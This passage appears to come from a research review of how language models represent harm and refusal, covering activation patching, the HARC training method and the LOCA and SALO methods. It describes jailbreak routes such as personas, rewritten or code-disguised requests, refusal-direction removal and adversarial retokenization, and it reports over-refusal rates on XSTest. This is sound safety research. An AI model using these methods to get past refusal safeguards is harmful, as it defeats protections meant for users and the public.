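*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) ran a related control for directions that separate true from false statements. It replaced the colon at the end of a prompt with a full stop and got a very similar direction, especially in the later layers. This suggests that the choice of final token matters little, but the change applied to both true and false statements. Harmful and harmless requests may have different endings, so the useful control would be to calculate the direction from requests that all end in the same token.

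### Training both signals to respond to harm

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended the comparison into the reply and then built a training method on it. The name stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. They took the two prompt directions at the same positions as Zhao and colleagues, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts from two different datasets, so different endings could affect their harmfulness direction too. For the reply, they averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens and calculated two more directions:

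$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{reply}}\propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{reply}}\propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}}-\bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

They obtained the harmful replies by removing the refusal direction from the model.

These four directions help with a weakness in the original study. Zhao and colleagues took their two directions from different positions, so the low cosine between them might reflect position rather than meaning. In layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, the two harmfulness directions stay aligned between prompt and reply, while harmfulness and refusal have a cosine of only 0.27 within the reply, so meaning matters more than position. Position matters more in the same layer of Qwen2.5 7B, where the two harmfulness directions have a cosine of 0.31, and harmfulness and refusal have a cosine of 0.69 within the reply. The case for two separate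 concepts is therefore weaker in Qwen.

The separation also varies by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two prompt directions are most similar around layer 12 and move apart between layers 20 and 28. This would fit a process in which the harm signal first passes from the request to the template and then becomes a refusal signal in later layers. However, cosines measure only similarity, and in Qwen2.5 the similarity does not peak in the middle layers.

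Chua and colleagues then looked at three kinds of attack that had succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B:

| Kind of attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is given a persona | present | suppressed | strong |
| Another model rewrites the request | negative | present | strong |
| The request is disguised as code | about as low as for harmless prompts | about as low as for harmless prompts | moderate |

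The persona attack fits the two-stage account well, because the harm signal is present but the model doesn't refuse. With the code attack, the model shows little sign of recognising harm until it is already writing the harmful reply, so recognition doesn't always come first. The rewriting attack is the hardest to fit to the account, because the refusal signal is active at the end of the prompt and yet the model complies. In Qwen2.5, rewritten requests had moderate to high scores on both the harm and refusal signals and still succeeded, so a hidden state that points along the refusal direction is evidently not enough to produce a refusal.

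HARC fine-tunes the model so that harmful prompts activate both directions. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the state at the last request token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the state at a closing template token and the refusal direction. The losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max(0,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$
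$$L_{\text{harmless}}=\max(0,p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is the level that both signals should reach. With an invented $m$ of 0.3, a harmful prompt with $p_{\text{harm}}=0.4$ and $p_{\text{ref}}=0.1$ has a loss of 0.2, all of it from the missing refusal signal. The same losses apply to the reply. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original.

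These losses have a separate term for each signal, and the signals rise together because both terms apply to the same harmful prompts. Despite the name, nothing in the losses makes one signal depend on the other. Chua and colleagues describe the coupling as indirect, and the two directions did become more alike in the layers they trained. But the training could succeed by strengthening two separate routes to refusal, so its success doesn't prove that the first signal causes the second.

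The table compares HARC with the original model and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. It covers four attacks that use harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The last column averages five tests of general ability.

| Model | Version | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
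| Llama 3.1 8B | original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the models refuse more of everything, while HARC made them more selective, as one would expect if they already recognised harm well but that recognition was poorly linked to refusal. The code attack was an exception, but it supports the same interpretation. It leaves almost no harm signal in the prompt, so the training had little to strengthen, and the attack's success rate fell only from 35.0 to 29.0 per cent on Llama and from 41.7 to 34.0 per cent on Qwen.

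Versions trained only on prompt positions or only on reply positions reduced harmful answers about as much as the full version, although each worked best against different attacks. The method therefore doesn't single out one position as the place where refusal happens. Training on both kinds of position mainly reduced over-refusal. Fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples undid the effect of this training.

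### Do attention and MLP layers divide the work?

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for the two stages in the model's components instead of its token positions. They compared 18 base models with their chat versions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the chat models, they took all measurements at the position just before the first word of the answer.

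For recognition, they trained probes on what each attention or MLP component adds to the hidden state. For refusal, they read word scores $z$ from the state $h$ at each layer and compared refusal words $\mathcal R$ with compliance words $\mathcal C$:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h)=\log\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}e^{z_r(h)}-\log\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}e^{z_c(h)}$$

The amount of refusal a component "writes" is the change in this score when the component adds its output. Weng and colleagues then subtracted the average amount for harmless prompts from the average amount for harmful ones.

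Probes detected harm better from attention than from MLPs in all 36 models, with the largest gap in early layers. The architecture explains part of this, because only attention can move information about the request to a later position. However, MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did in all 18 chat models.

Harm was already readable in the base models, and chat training didn't make it systematically more readable, but it did increase MLP refusal writing in every pair. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23 per cent of the positive MLP writing before training, close to the 25 per cent expected from an even spread, and 64 per cent afterwards. Together with the fine-tuning experiment by Zhao and colleagues, these results suggest that training can add or remove refusal while leaving harm recognition largely unchanged.

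Weng and colleagues next tested whether the stages are connected. They inserted attention outputs from a harmful prompt into a harmless one at the same position, which raised the refusal score. They then repeated the swap while resetting later MLP outputs to their original values, and measured how much of the rise disappeared. They also ran the test in the opposite direction.

| Model, with reasoning off | Effect blocked, harmful into harmless | Effect blocked, harmless into harmful |
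|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | no clear effect to block |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 69% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19% | 11% |

The change also appeared in Gemma 4's full replies. The model refused 14 of 100 harmless requests normally, 58 after the attention swap, and 16 once the MLP outputs were reset. Qwen3.5 refused 29, 29 and 31 under the same three conditions, so the proposed pathway had no visible effect on its behaviour.

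In a separate comparison on the first three models, resetting MLPs blocked more of the effect than resetting attention in the same layers. The choice of MLP layers mattered less. In Gemma 4, resetting a random set of later MLPs blocked 74 and 84 per cent of the effect in the two directions, almost as much as resetting the selected ones. As with the template swaps, the late MLPs may only pass on an earlier decision, here by turning it into words.

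Weng and colleagues measured both recognition and refusal at the end of the prompt, so they don't test whether recognition happens at the end of the request. They found recognition in earlier layers and refusal in later ones. In six models that can reason before answering, harm could be detected throughout the reasoning, but a strong refusal signal was written only where the answer began.

Their findings on over-refusal seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues. Harmless requests that a model refused had higher recognition scores than harmless requests it answered, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that over-refused requests look harmless at the end of the request. The different positions may explain this, but both results could also hold at a single position. If ordinary harmless requests scored 0 for harm, harmful ones 10 and over-refused ones 3, the over-refused requests would be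 closer to the harmless group but still above its average. In that case, the model would have detected a weak sign of harm and the refusal stage would have reacted to it too strongly, rather than the model recognising the request as harmless and refusing it anyway.

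## Does refusal start right after the harmful word?

Zhao and colleagues looked for the harm signal at the last token of the request, when the model has processed all of it. But a model can respond to a harmful word as early as the next token, the refusal onset. Hu and colleagues found the strongest effect there. They call the whole pattern of influential states, across layers and positions, the refusal trajectory.

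### Changing a single word

Hu and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ in one word. The pairs include requests for a guide to "identify" or "hack" a neighbour's Wi-Fi and questions about how to "assemble" or "steal" a car. They copied the hidden states at one position from the harmful prompt into the harmless one, three neighbouring layers at a time.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend pairs of this kind over the older method of adding random noise to the key word, because noise can disturb parts of the model unrelated to the behaviour under study. One-word pairs also transfer less unrelated content than the pairs used by Leong and colleagues, which match only in length.

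Repeating the test at every position and layer gives a map of where copied states matter. The score in each cell is the cross-entropy of a typical refusal opening, in effect

$$L=-\log p(\text{“I'm sorry”}\mid \text{patched prompt})$$

If the patched model gives this opening a probability of 0.01, $L$ is 4.6, and if the probability is 0.5, $L$ is 0.7. Low values therefore mark the states that push the model towards refusing.

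Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the harmful word, and attention carries information only forward, so the map must show the effect starting at that word and moving only to later positions. The architecture doesn't determine which later position will matter most.

Hu and colleagues lined up the maps of 40 pairs on the harmful word and averaged them. In the middle layers, the effect peaked at the token right after that word, faded over the following tokens, and partly returned at the end of the prompt. Some of the fading could come from the averaging, because only longer prompts have a fifth or sixth token after the harmful word, so the averages there may cover fewer prompts.

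The partial return at the end fits a result in Mohammad's *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. At the last token, the harm signal rose steadily from layer to layer for harmful prompts but stayed flat or fluctuated for harmless ones. A signal can fade from one position to the next and still build up through the layers at the last position, because attention heads there can collect it from anywhere in the prompt. However, Mohammad measured what is readable at the last token, not whether the model uses it.

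### What does the copied state contain?

Some attention heads copy information from each token to the next, which is a simpler explanation for the peak at the next token than a decision to refuse. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which such a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" so that a later component can predict "Prize". Here, a similar head would put the information "the previous word was 'hack'" at the refusal onset. Copying that state into the harmless prompt would then bring the harmful word with it, and the model could compute the refusal at a later token.

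The state at the onset also can't contain a final decision about whether to refuse, because the model hasn't yet processed the rest of the request at that position. After "How do I kill a", the next words could be "Python process". Hu and colleagues describe refusal as "actively constructed" in the middle of the sentence, which is possible if "refusal" here means a provisional signal that later tokens can strengthen or cancel.

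A copied state might also cause a refusal just by disturbing the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found this in a different setting, an attack that makes the model's reply begin with words of agreement. Under this attack, the model refused at most 7 per cent of harmful requests. Replacing the state at the start of the reply with the average state from harmful prompts raised refusals to 100 per cent, but the average state from harmless prompts did the same at every layer. The patch therefore worked by breaking the forced continuation, not by restoring a signal about harm.

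This is less of a threat to the one-word experiments, because there the patched request is harmless and a disturbed model has no obvious reason to refuse it. But the model might still apologise for not understanding, and a measure based on "I'm sorry" would count that as movement towards refusal. Hu and colleagues checked their method by copying identical states from before the changed word, but this can't rule out the problem because copying identical states disturbs nothing. A better control would copy the state from a second harmless prompt with a different word in that position. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends control patches with unrelated states for the same reason.

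### One token against six

In a larger follow-up with 160 pairs, Hu and colleagues compared the refusal onset directly with the final token. They used two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, and varied the patch between one, three and six tokens and between one and three layers. This time they measured the share of harmless prompts that the model refused after the patch.

With a patch covering one token and three layers, patching the onset made Llama refuse more than 60 per cent of the harmless prompts at the best layer, compared with about 30 per cent for patching the final token. Three-token patches also caused more refusals at the onset than at the final position, in both models. With six-token patches, the final position produced slightly more refusals.

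Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to overlap. The test prompts are short, so a six-token window at the end of the prompt also includes the refusal onset. This is plausible, and it makes the six-token result weak evidence about the final token. The wider windows around the onset have a similar problem. If they are centred on it, as the description of the experiment suggests, they include the harmful word, and copying that word's state in an early layer is nearly the same as adding the word to the prompt. The one-token comparison is therefore the cleanest of the three.

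Even that comparison uses three layers at once, so the figure of 60 per cent is their joint effect, and the effect of any single layer could be much smaller. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, patching three MLP layers together gave a peak 1.4 times as high as the sum of the three separate effects. With five layers, it was 1.75 times as high. Using several layers together doesn't obviously favour the onset, because the comparison used three at both positions, but it could enlarge one effect more than the other.

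### The harmful word's neighbour or the end of the question?

When a short question ends in the harmful word, the question mark is the refusal onset, the sentence boundary and the last token of the request, so an effect at that token doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The extra maps that Hu and colleagues give for Qwen2.5 7B avoid this problem. The table compares them with an invented question that has it:

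| Harmful version of the request | Refusal onset | Rest of the request |
|---|---|---|
| How do I build a bomb? (invented) | ? | nothing |
| guide to hack my neighbour's Wi-Fi | my | neighbour's Wi-Fi |
| detailed porn site list please. | site | list please. |
| procedure to steal a car | a | car |

In all three real examples, the effect spreads from the harmful word to the tokens right after it, with no punctuation in between, so a strong effect near the harmful word can occur without a sentence boundary. But three prompts are too few to rule out that a boundary adds to the effect, and the averages over 40 and 160 pairs may still mix the two kinds of request.

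The published numbers allow a rough check on the 160 pairs. Suppose that the onset is also the final token in a share $f$ of them. In those pairs the two one-token patches are identical, so any difference between the refusal rates has to come from the rest:

$$R_{\text{onset}}-R_{\text{final}}=(1-f)(a-b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the refusal rates from the two patches in the remaining pairs. Since $a-b$ can't exceed 1 and the difference in Llama is about 0.3, $1-f$ must be at least about 0.3. The onset and the final token are therefore at different positions in at least about 48 of the 160 pairs.

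This helps only if "final token" means the end of the request. Hu and colleagues define it as the terminal token of the input and give the instruction boundary as an example, so it is unclear whether the closing template comes after it. If they mean the last template token, it never coincides with the refusal onset, and the calculation provides no evidence about question marks. The six-token result also becomes harder to explain. In the sixteen-token example, a six-token window ending at position 16 covers the question mark at position 11 and the closing template. It could overlap with the onset only if the onset were that question mark. On this reading, the overlap that Hu and colleagues describe would mean that many of their Llama prompts do not distinguish the token right after the harmful word from the end of the sentence.

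### Does the early signal settle the outcome?

Hu and colleagues use one-way attention to explain why a detector can still recognise a harmful request when an attack has suppressed the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. Their detector, SALO, reads the hidden states of all tokens in a band of middle layers and finds the strongest local pattern. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest. On Llama 3.1 8B, it caught 85.4 per cent of requests with a machine-generated ending, while a linear probe caught 64.2 per cent.

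The signal was concentrated at a few positions. When the researchers averaged over positions instead of taking the strongest response, detection of one family of rewritten requests fell from 100 per cent to zero. Looking at several neighbouring tokens together mattered less. A version of the detector that examined each position separately caught 80 per cent of the requests with machine-generated endings and did slightly better than the full version on plain harmful requests.

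SALO learned from prompts labelled harmful or harmless, so it may detect the harm signal that Zhao and colleagues distinguish from refusal. Its success also doesn't show that the model acts on the signal. Because attention is one-way, an attacker who adds text after a request without editing it can't change the state at the refusal onset. If the model refuses the original request but answers the longer version, the state at the onset can't by itself guarantee a refusal.

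### The smallest changes that restore a refusal

Kumar and Ahuja's method, LOCA, instead starts with harmful requests that the model refuses when worded plainly but answers when rewritten. It then searches for the few changes that make the model refuse the rewritten versions too.

LOCA builds on a method from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025), which finds the features in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B that most affect the refusal direction in later layers. Each feature is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe each hidden state as a combination of a few recurring patterns. When the prompt asked for a strategy for hugging a person, the method picked out a feature for sexual content. Adding that feature to the prompt made the model refuse.

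Lee and colleagues summed each feature's estimated effect over all tokens, so their method identifies which features matter but not at which tokens. One reader commented that one of the selected features seemed to respond mostly at the ends of phrases about processes that lead to something terrible. Summing over tokens hides this kind of detail.

Kumar and Ahuja keep the tokens separate. Their procedure has four steps:

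1. It matches the tokens of the two requests. The plain request is usually shorter, so the method repeats its tokens until the lengths agree. Template tokens match one to one.
2. For every token and feature, it estimates how much closer the model's first-word prediction would come to the prediction for the refused request if that feature took its value from the refused request.
3. It makes the change with the largest estimated benefit.
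4. It recalculates all the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times.

The estimate in the second step is

$$d(i,v)=\big[\nabla_{h_i}\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p_j)^{\top}v\big]\,\big[(h_{o,M(i)}-h_i)^{\top}v\big]$$

KL measures the difference between the first-word predictions for the plain request, $p_o$, and the rewritten one, $p_j$. The state of token $i$ in the rewritten request is $h_i$, the state of its matching token in the plain request is $h_{o,M(i)}$, and $v$ is the feature's direction. The first bracket is the slope, or how quickly the difference changes along $v$, and the second is the distance to move. With invented numbers, a slope of −2 and a distance of 1.5 give a predicted reduction of 3, while a slope of −5 and a distance of 0.1 give 0.5. LOCA would choose the first change, although the second has the steeper slope.

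These estimates agreed fairly well with the real effects, with a correlation of 0.81 over 28,000 changes. But they were least accurate in the earliest layers, and LOCA's tendency to select instruction tokens was clearest at layer 3 of Llama 3.1 8B. The method restored refusal in every tested case from layer 7 in Llama, but it needed changes at about layer 22 in Qwen3 8B and at layer 36 or later in Gemma 3 27B. The evidence that the signal starts in the request therefore comes mainly from Llama and the small Gemma 2 model.

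Unlike in the experiment with forced openings, the changes probably don't generally work just by disturbing the attack. Kumar and Ahuja also allowed two earlier methods 20 changes, but those methods usually failed to restore refusal. Averaging the slopes over tokens also made LOCA much worse, so it matters which token receives a change.

The source of the new value mattered much less. Matching the instruction tokens at random worked about as well as matching them in order. This could still fit with a signal concentrated right after the harmful word, even though most random matches would miss it. Many of LOCA's changes reduce features associated with harmless text, and almost any token of a plain harmful request could supply a low value for those. Kumar and Ahuja suggest instead that most tokens of the plain request carry similar safety information.

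### When "assistant" counts as punctuation

In middle layers, LOCA almost exclusively selected tokens that Kumar and Ahuja classify as punctuation. Their classification counts every closing template token as punctuation, including the word "assistant", so a shift from the request to the template also appears as a shift from words to punctuation. The result is therefore not strong evidence that refusal depends on sentence boundaries.

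The interesting figure is the share of punctuation among the chosen request tokens alone. If $T$ is the share of all choices that fall in the template and $P$ the share classified as punctuation, it is

$$\frac{P-T}{1-T}$$

Suppose that 60 per cent of the chosen tokens are template tokens, all of which count as punctuation. Then 88 per cent of the chosen request tokens are punctuation marks if punctuation makes up 95 per cent of all choices, but only 25 per cent are if it makes up 70 per cent. LOCA chose a fair number of request tokens in the middle layers, and nearly all its choices there counted as punctuation, so marks inside the request probably had some special role, though the size of that role depends heavily on the exact shares.

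One example, a request for illegal firearms inside a long text that gives the model a privileged persona, shows the mixture. At layer 11 of Llama, two changes restored refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests at the template token "assistant", and the other weakened a feature for code-writing requests at a closing bracket and full stop, about 30 tokens before the end of the request. At layer 3, five changes were needed, and Kumar and Ahuja note that most were on punctuation. Two were on full stops in the request, two on template tokens, and one on part of a word.

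LOCA may have chosen the full stops in this example because of how it matches tokens. They are far from the closing template, so position at the end of the prompt can't explain the choice. The feature LOCA weakened at both full stops in layer 3 normally responds to full stops in text about chemical companies. When LOCA matches a full stop with an ordinary word from the plain request, a feature like this has a large value at the full stop and little or none at the word. LOCA therefore has a large change to make there, whether or not the model treats the end of a sentence as a special point for deciding to refuse.

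### Why the experiments point to different tokens

The patching studies differ in what they copy, in which direction, and how they measure the result:

| Study | Direction of copying | Size of the change | Measure | Where the effect was strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | harmful into harmless | one token, three layers | refusal rate | token after the harmful word |
| Leong and colleagues, main test | harmless into harmful | a whole region, selected heads | compliance probe | closing template |
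| Leong and colleagues, reverse test | harmful into harmless | one template token, one layer | compliance probe | template tokens before the last |
| Kumar and Ahuja | refused request into answered request | one feature of one token at a time | first-word prediction | request tokens early, template tokens later |

The experiment in the first row tests sufficiency and the one in the second tests necessity, so a signal that starts near the harmful word and passes through the template can produce both results. Nguyen and colleagues also copied harmless states into harmful prompts, so the large effects they found in late layers don't contradict a peak in the middle layers when harmful states are copied into harmless prompts.

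The refusal signal seems to reach the reply by several routes, not only through the final token. If the whole signal had to pass through that token, copying its state at the right layer should work at least as well as copying the state at the onset. In Llama 3.2 3B, it worked only about half as well. Lee and colleagues similarly describe attention heads spreading the signal over many positions in the middle layers.

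A small invented model shows how this could produce the published results. Let the refusal onset carry a signal $h$, which each of five template tokens copies, so $t_1=\dots=t_5=h$. The model refuses if

$$s=0.2\,(t_1+t_2+t_3+t_4+t_5)>0.5$$

| Change | $s$ | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt, signal added at the onset | 1.0 | refusal |
| Harmless prompt, signal added at one template token | 0.2 | answer |
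| Harmless prompt, signal added at three template tokens | 0.6 | refusal |
| Harmful prompt, signal removed from all template tokens | 0.0 | answer |
| Harmful prompt, signal removed from the onset after the template has copied it | 1.0 | refusal |

One token is enough to trigger refusal at the onset because five others copy the signal from it. A single template token isn't enough, but a wider window is. Removing the signal from the whole template stops the refusal, as in the main test by Leong and colleagues. Removing it from the onset has no effect if the other tokens have already copied it. Each experiment would single out a different part of the same model, which has one source and five relays.

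The result also depends on how the effect is measured. Adding the signal at one template token moves the score a fifth of the way to its maximum but leaves the refusal rate at zero, so a probe would detect a partial effect that the refusal rate misses. Zhang and Nanda found that this kind of choice can change the ranking of positions. When they corrupted the name of a subject with noise, its last token had 1.74 times the effect of its middle tokens if they measured probability, but only 0.77 times if they measured the difference between the scores of two answers. The refusal rate is all-or-nothing for each prompt, so part of the onset's lead could come from prompts where the onset pushes the model just past the threshold and the final token falls just short.

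None of these studies tests whether the refusal onset is necessary. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying the harm signal into a harmless prompt gives evidence that it is sufficient, but doesn't identify the components that refusal needs. In a real harmful prompt, the template tokens can also get information directly from the harmful word's position or from other signs of harm later in the request. Removing the signal from the onset might therefore not prevent refusal, even though adding it to a harmless prompt is often enough to cause one.

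## Do punctuation, spacing and token boundaries matter in themselves?

Kumar and Ahuja's method sometimes restored a refusal by changing the state at a full stop, although it may have selected that position because of how it matches tokens. A full stop has little meaning of its own, so if it affects refusal, the most likely reason is that the model stores information there. Punctuation that closes a clause comes after all of the clause's words, so an attention head at that position can use information from the whole clause and store the result there for later tokens to use.

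### How a comma can carry a clause

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found this kind of storage while studying how GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families without chat training, track whether a text is positive or negative. In one task, Pythia 2.8B was given a prompt saying that John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both were invited to a gala. It then had to predict whether one of them felt excited or nervous. Some of the attention heads involved attended mainly to the comma after that person's preference, and less to the words before it. They passed the information to the place near the end where the name appeared again, and later heads read it from there.

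To measure how much information the commas carried, the researchers replaced value states, the content that attention heads read, with those from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't read from other positions instead. They measured the difference between the scores for "excited" and "nervous".

| Value states replaced | Change in the score difference |
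|---|---|
| Whole clause, including the comma | −75% |
| Words before the comma | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

The commas therefore contributed about as much as the words they followed. But because the attention weights were fixed, the experiment shows how much the model normally uses the commas, not whether it could work without them.

In a second version, each preference ended in a full stop and some irrelevant text followed it. Tigges and colleagues compared the effect of replacing the full stops with the effect of replacing the words before them. If the two effects add up, as they did for the commas, a ratio of $r$ means that the full stops carry a share $r/(1+r)$ of the total:

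| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Ratio, full stop to words | Share carried by the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

The model relied more on the full stop when the preference was further from where it was needed. If refusal worked the same way, the full stop would matter least in a one-sentence request, where only a few template tokens separate it from the reply, and more in the middle of a long prompt. Most of the refusal experiments so far use short requests.

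The researchers also tested ordinary film reviews, keeping only those that contained a comma and that Pythia classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much. But the score difference fell by 71 per cent with removal at every token and by 18 per cent with removal only at the commas, about a quarter as much.

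Storage of this kind doesn't require punctuation. In a simpler task, GPT-2 collected the sentiment of a review at the second occurrence of the word "movie". If a clause doesn't end with a full stop, a model may therefore use a nearby noun or the closing template instead.

### Do models need the marks?

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether full stops and question marks are necessary or sufficient for a correct answer. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on short logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The possible answers were true, false and unknown, and each model learned to answer correctly at least 93 per cent of the time.

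The researchers then zeroed the hidden states at the punctuation marks, one layer at a time. If accuracy collapsed, the marks were necessary at that layer. They also did the reverse, zeroing every state except those at the marks, to test whether the marks were sufficient to keep accuracy high.

| Model | Layers where the marks were sufficient | Layers where they were both necessary and sufficient |
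|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7 to 11 | five of twelve |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | first and last | first only |
| Gemma 2B | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

Much of the GPT-2 result may reflect the question mark's position rather than its role as punctuation. The question mark is the last token of the example prompt, so a model that takes its answer from the last position has to depend on it in the late layers. When Chauhan and colleagues tested the two marks separately in GPT-2, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. The marks weren't both necessary and sufficient in the final layer of DeepSeek or Gemma, so those models probably take their answers from some other position, which may partly explain the differences in the table.

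Setting states to zero also disturbs the model in ways unrelated to missing information. At layer 4, GPT-2 did well when only the question mark was left, but badly when the researchers zeroed only the full stops. Restoring more of the other tokens lowered its accuracy. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that these tokens "dilute" the question mark. Whatever the reason, a drop in accuracy after zeroing the full stops doesn't show that only the full stops held the missing information.

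Their other experiment is easier to interpret because it inserts a real state instead of zeros. They took the state at the full stop after a sentence such as "Ben is purple", copied it to the full stop after "Dave is nice", and asked whether Ben was purple. DeepSeek answered according to the copied sentence about 60 per cent of the time when they copied the state at layer 4, and about 20 per cent of the time at other layers. GPT-2 also did so most often at layer 4. Copying the states at the sentence's words, but not at its full stop, worked well in the earliest layers and much less well by layer 4. These results suggest that in both models the content of the sentence moves to the full stop within the first few layers.

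Copying the full stop had almost no effect in Gemma. Chauhan and colleagues suggest this could be because Gemma has a longer context window or was trained on another model's outputs, but the three models differ in many other ways. Leong and colleagues did find strong effects at a closing quotation mark in Gemma 2 2B, so a model may store information at punctuation in one task but not in another.

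Sparse autoencoders also find features for these marks. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) describes several in the small model SmolLM2, including one that responds to full stops and ellipses at the ends of sentences. This shows that the model represents where a sentence ends, but not how it uses that information.

### The missing test

These studies deal with sentiment, logic puzzles and features in small models rather than safety, and none of the researchers measured refusal. At most, the results make it plausible that a model could store a sign of harm at the end of a sentence.

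A direct test would take a complete harmful request, change only its final punctuation mark or join its sentences together, and count the refusals. The request should be complete because the model might continue an incomplete one instead of replying. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test. There is therefore no direct evidence for or against the popular claim that a full stop gives the guardrails a chance to act when the full stop is in the user's request.

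Changing a punctuation mark can also change the tokens around it or how the sentence reads. Some tokenizers merge a full stop with the line breaks after it, so deleting the full stop also replaces the neighbouring token. Replacing a question mark with a full stop can make a question read like a statement or a command, which matters because *Mood Matters* (2026) links refusal to the grammatical form of a command.

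In the closest experiment, reported in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first tokens of a reply and let base models write the rest. Starting Olmo 3 7B's reply with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 42 to 78 per cent. "Okay" alone raised it to 74.9 per cent. So the full stop and blank line, which form a single token in this model, seem to help mainly because "Okay" is the token most likely to follow them.

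Wang and colleagues then retrained the model from an intermediate stage on data in which "chicken" replaced "okay". Opening with "Chicken" then gave an accuracy of 37.2 per cent, up from 2.4 per cent with unedited data. The effect of an opening evidently comes from the training texts in which it appears. In a case study on safety, different openings also led to different patterns of refusal and compliance, which matched different types of training data. If punctuation in a request works the same way, its effect will depend on what a model was trained on and could differ between models.

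### The same text, split differently

Token boundaries allow a cleaner test than punctuation because they can change while the text stays the same. A tokenizer normally splits a text in one fixed way, but its vocabulary allows many others. For example, "river" can be one token or the two tokens "riv" and "er". Only someone who can send token numbers directly to a model can choose the split, which people typing into a chat window can't do.

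Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measure how far a split $t$ is from the usual one, $t_c$, by the number of extra tokens:

$$d(t)=|t|-|t_c|$$

They first tested the base version of OLMo-2 7B by making one extra token split at a time in twenty sentences and checking how well the model still predicted a fixed continuation. Over 526 possible splits, the median split made the continuation about 10 per cent less likely, and 39 per cent of the splits made it more likely. Most splits therefore had little effect, but a few had a large one. Splitting "river" in one sentence, for example, made the continuation about 56 times less likely.

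Next they gave the chat version 200 harmful requests. With the usual boundaries, it gave no unsafe replies. With random boundaries that added 21 to 40 tokens, 22.8 per cent of attempts led to an unsafe reply. When an automated search looked for boundaries that would make the model comply, 40 per cent of the requests led to one. Refusal therefore depends on token boundaries as well as on the text. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because Llama Guard graded the replies, and when a human annotator checked an earlier sample of 56 replies that it had marked as unsafe, only 39 were judged harmful.

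Adding or deleting a full stop usually changes one or two tokens, far fewer than the 21 to 40 extra tokens here, so these results don't show that such a small change would affect refusal.

### Why the new boundaries weaken refusal

When "river" is split into two tokens, the model has to recombine them. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the first few layers do this at the position of the word's last token, much as the sentiment of a clause can end up at the comma. The model could therefore still interpret a request correctly while losing some of what it needs to refuse.

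To test this, they trained two probes on states from the last closing template token. One distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and the other sorted harmful requests into six topics. They then applied both to 63 new harmful requests.

| Token boundaries | Requests classified as harmful | Topic identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Chosen by the search | 31.7% | 58.7% |

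The random splits added as many tokens as the splits found by the search. They damaged both kinds of information, but the search reduced only the first kind further. Always guessing the most common topic would have been right 35 per cent of the time, so the model still held a fair amount of information about the requests' topics.

Wolf and colleagues call the first probe a refusal probe. It could have learned to detect either harm or refusal, because the model refused nearly all the harmful requests that had their usual boundaries. It more likely learned refusal, since Zhao and colleagues found that states at this position group by whether the model refuses.

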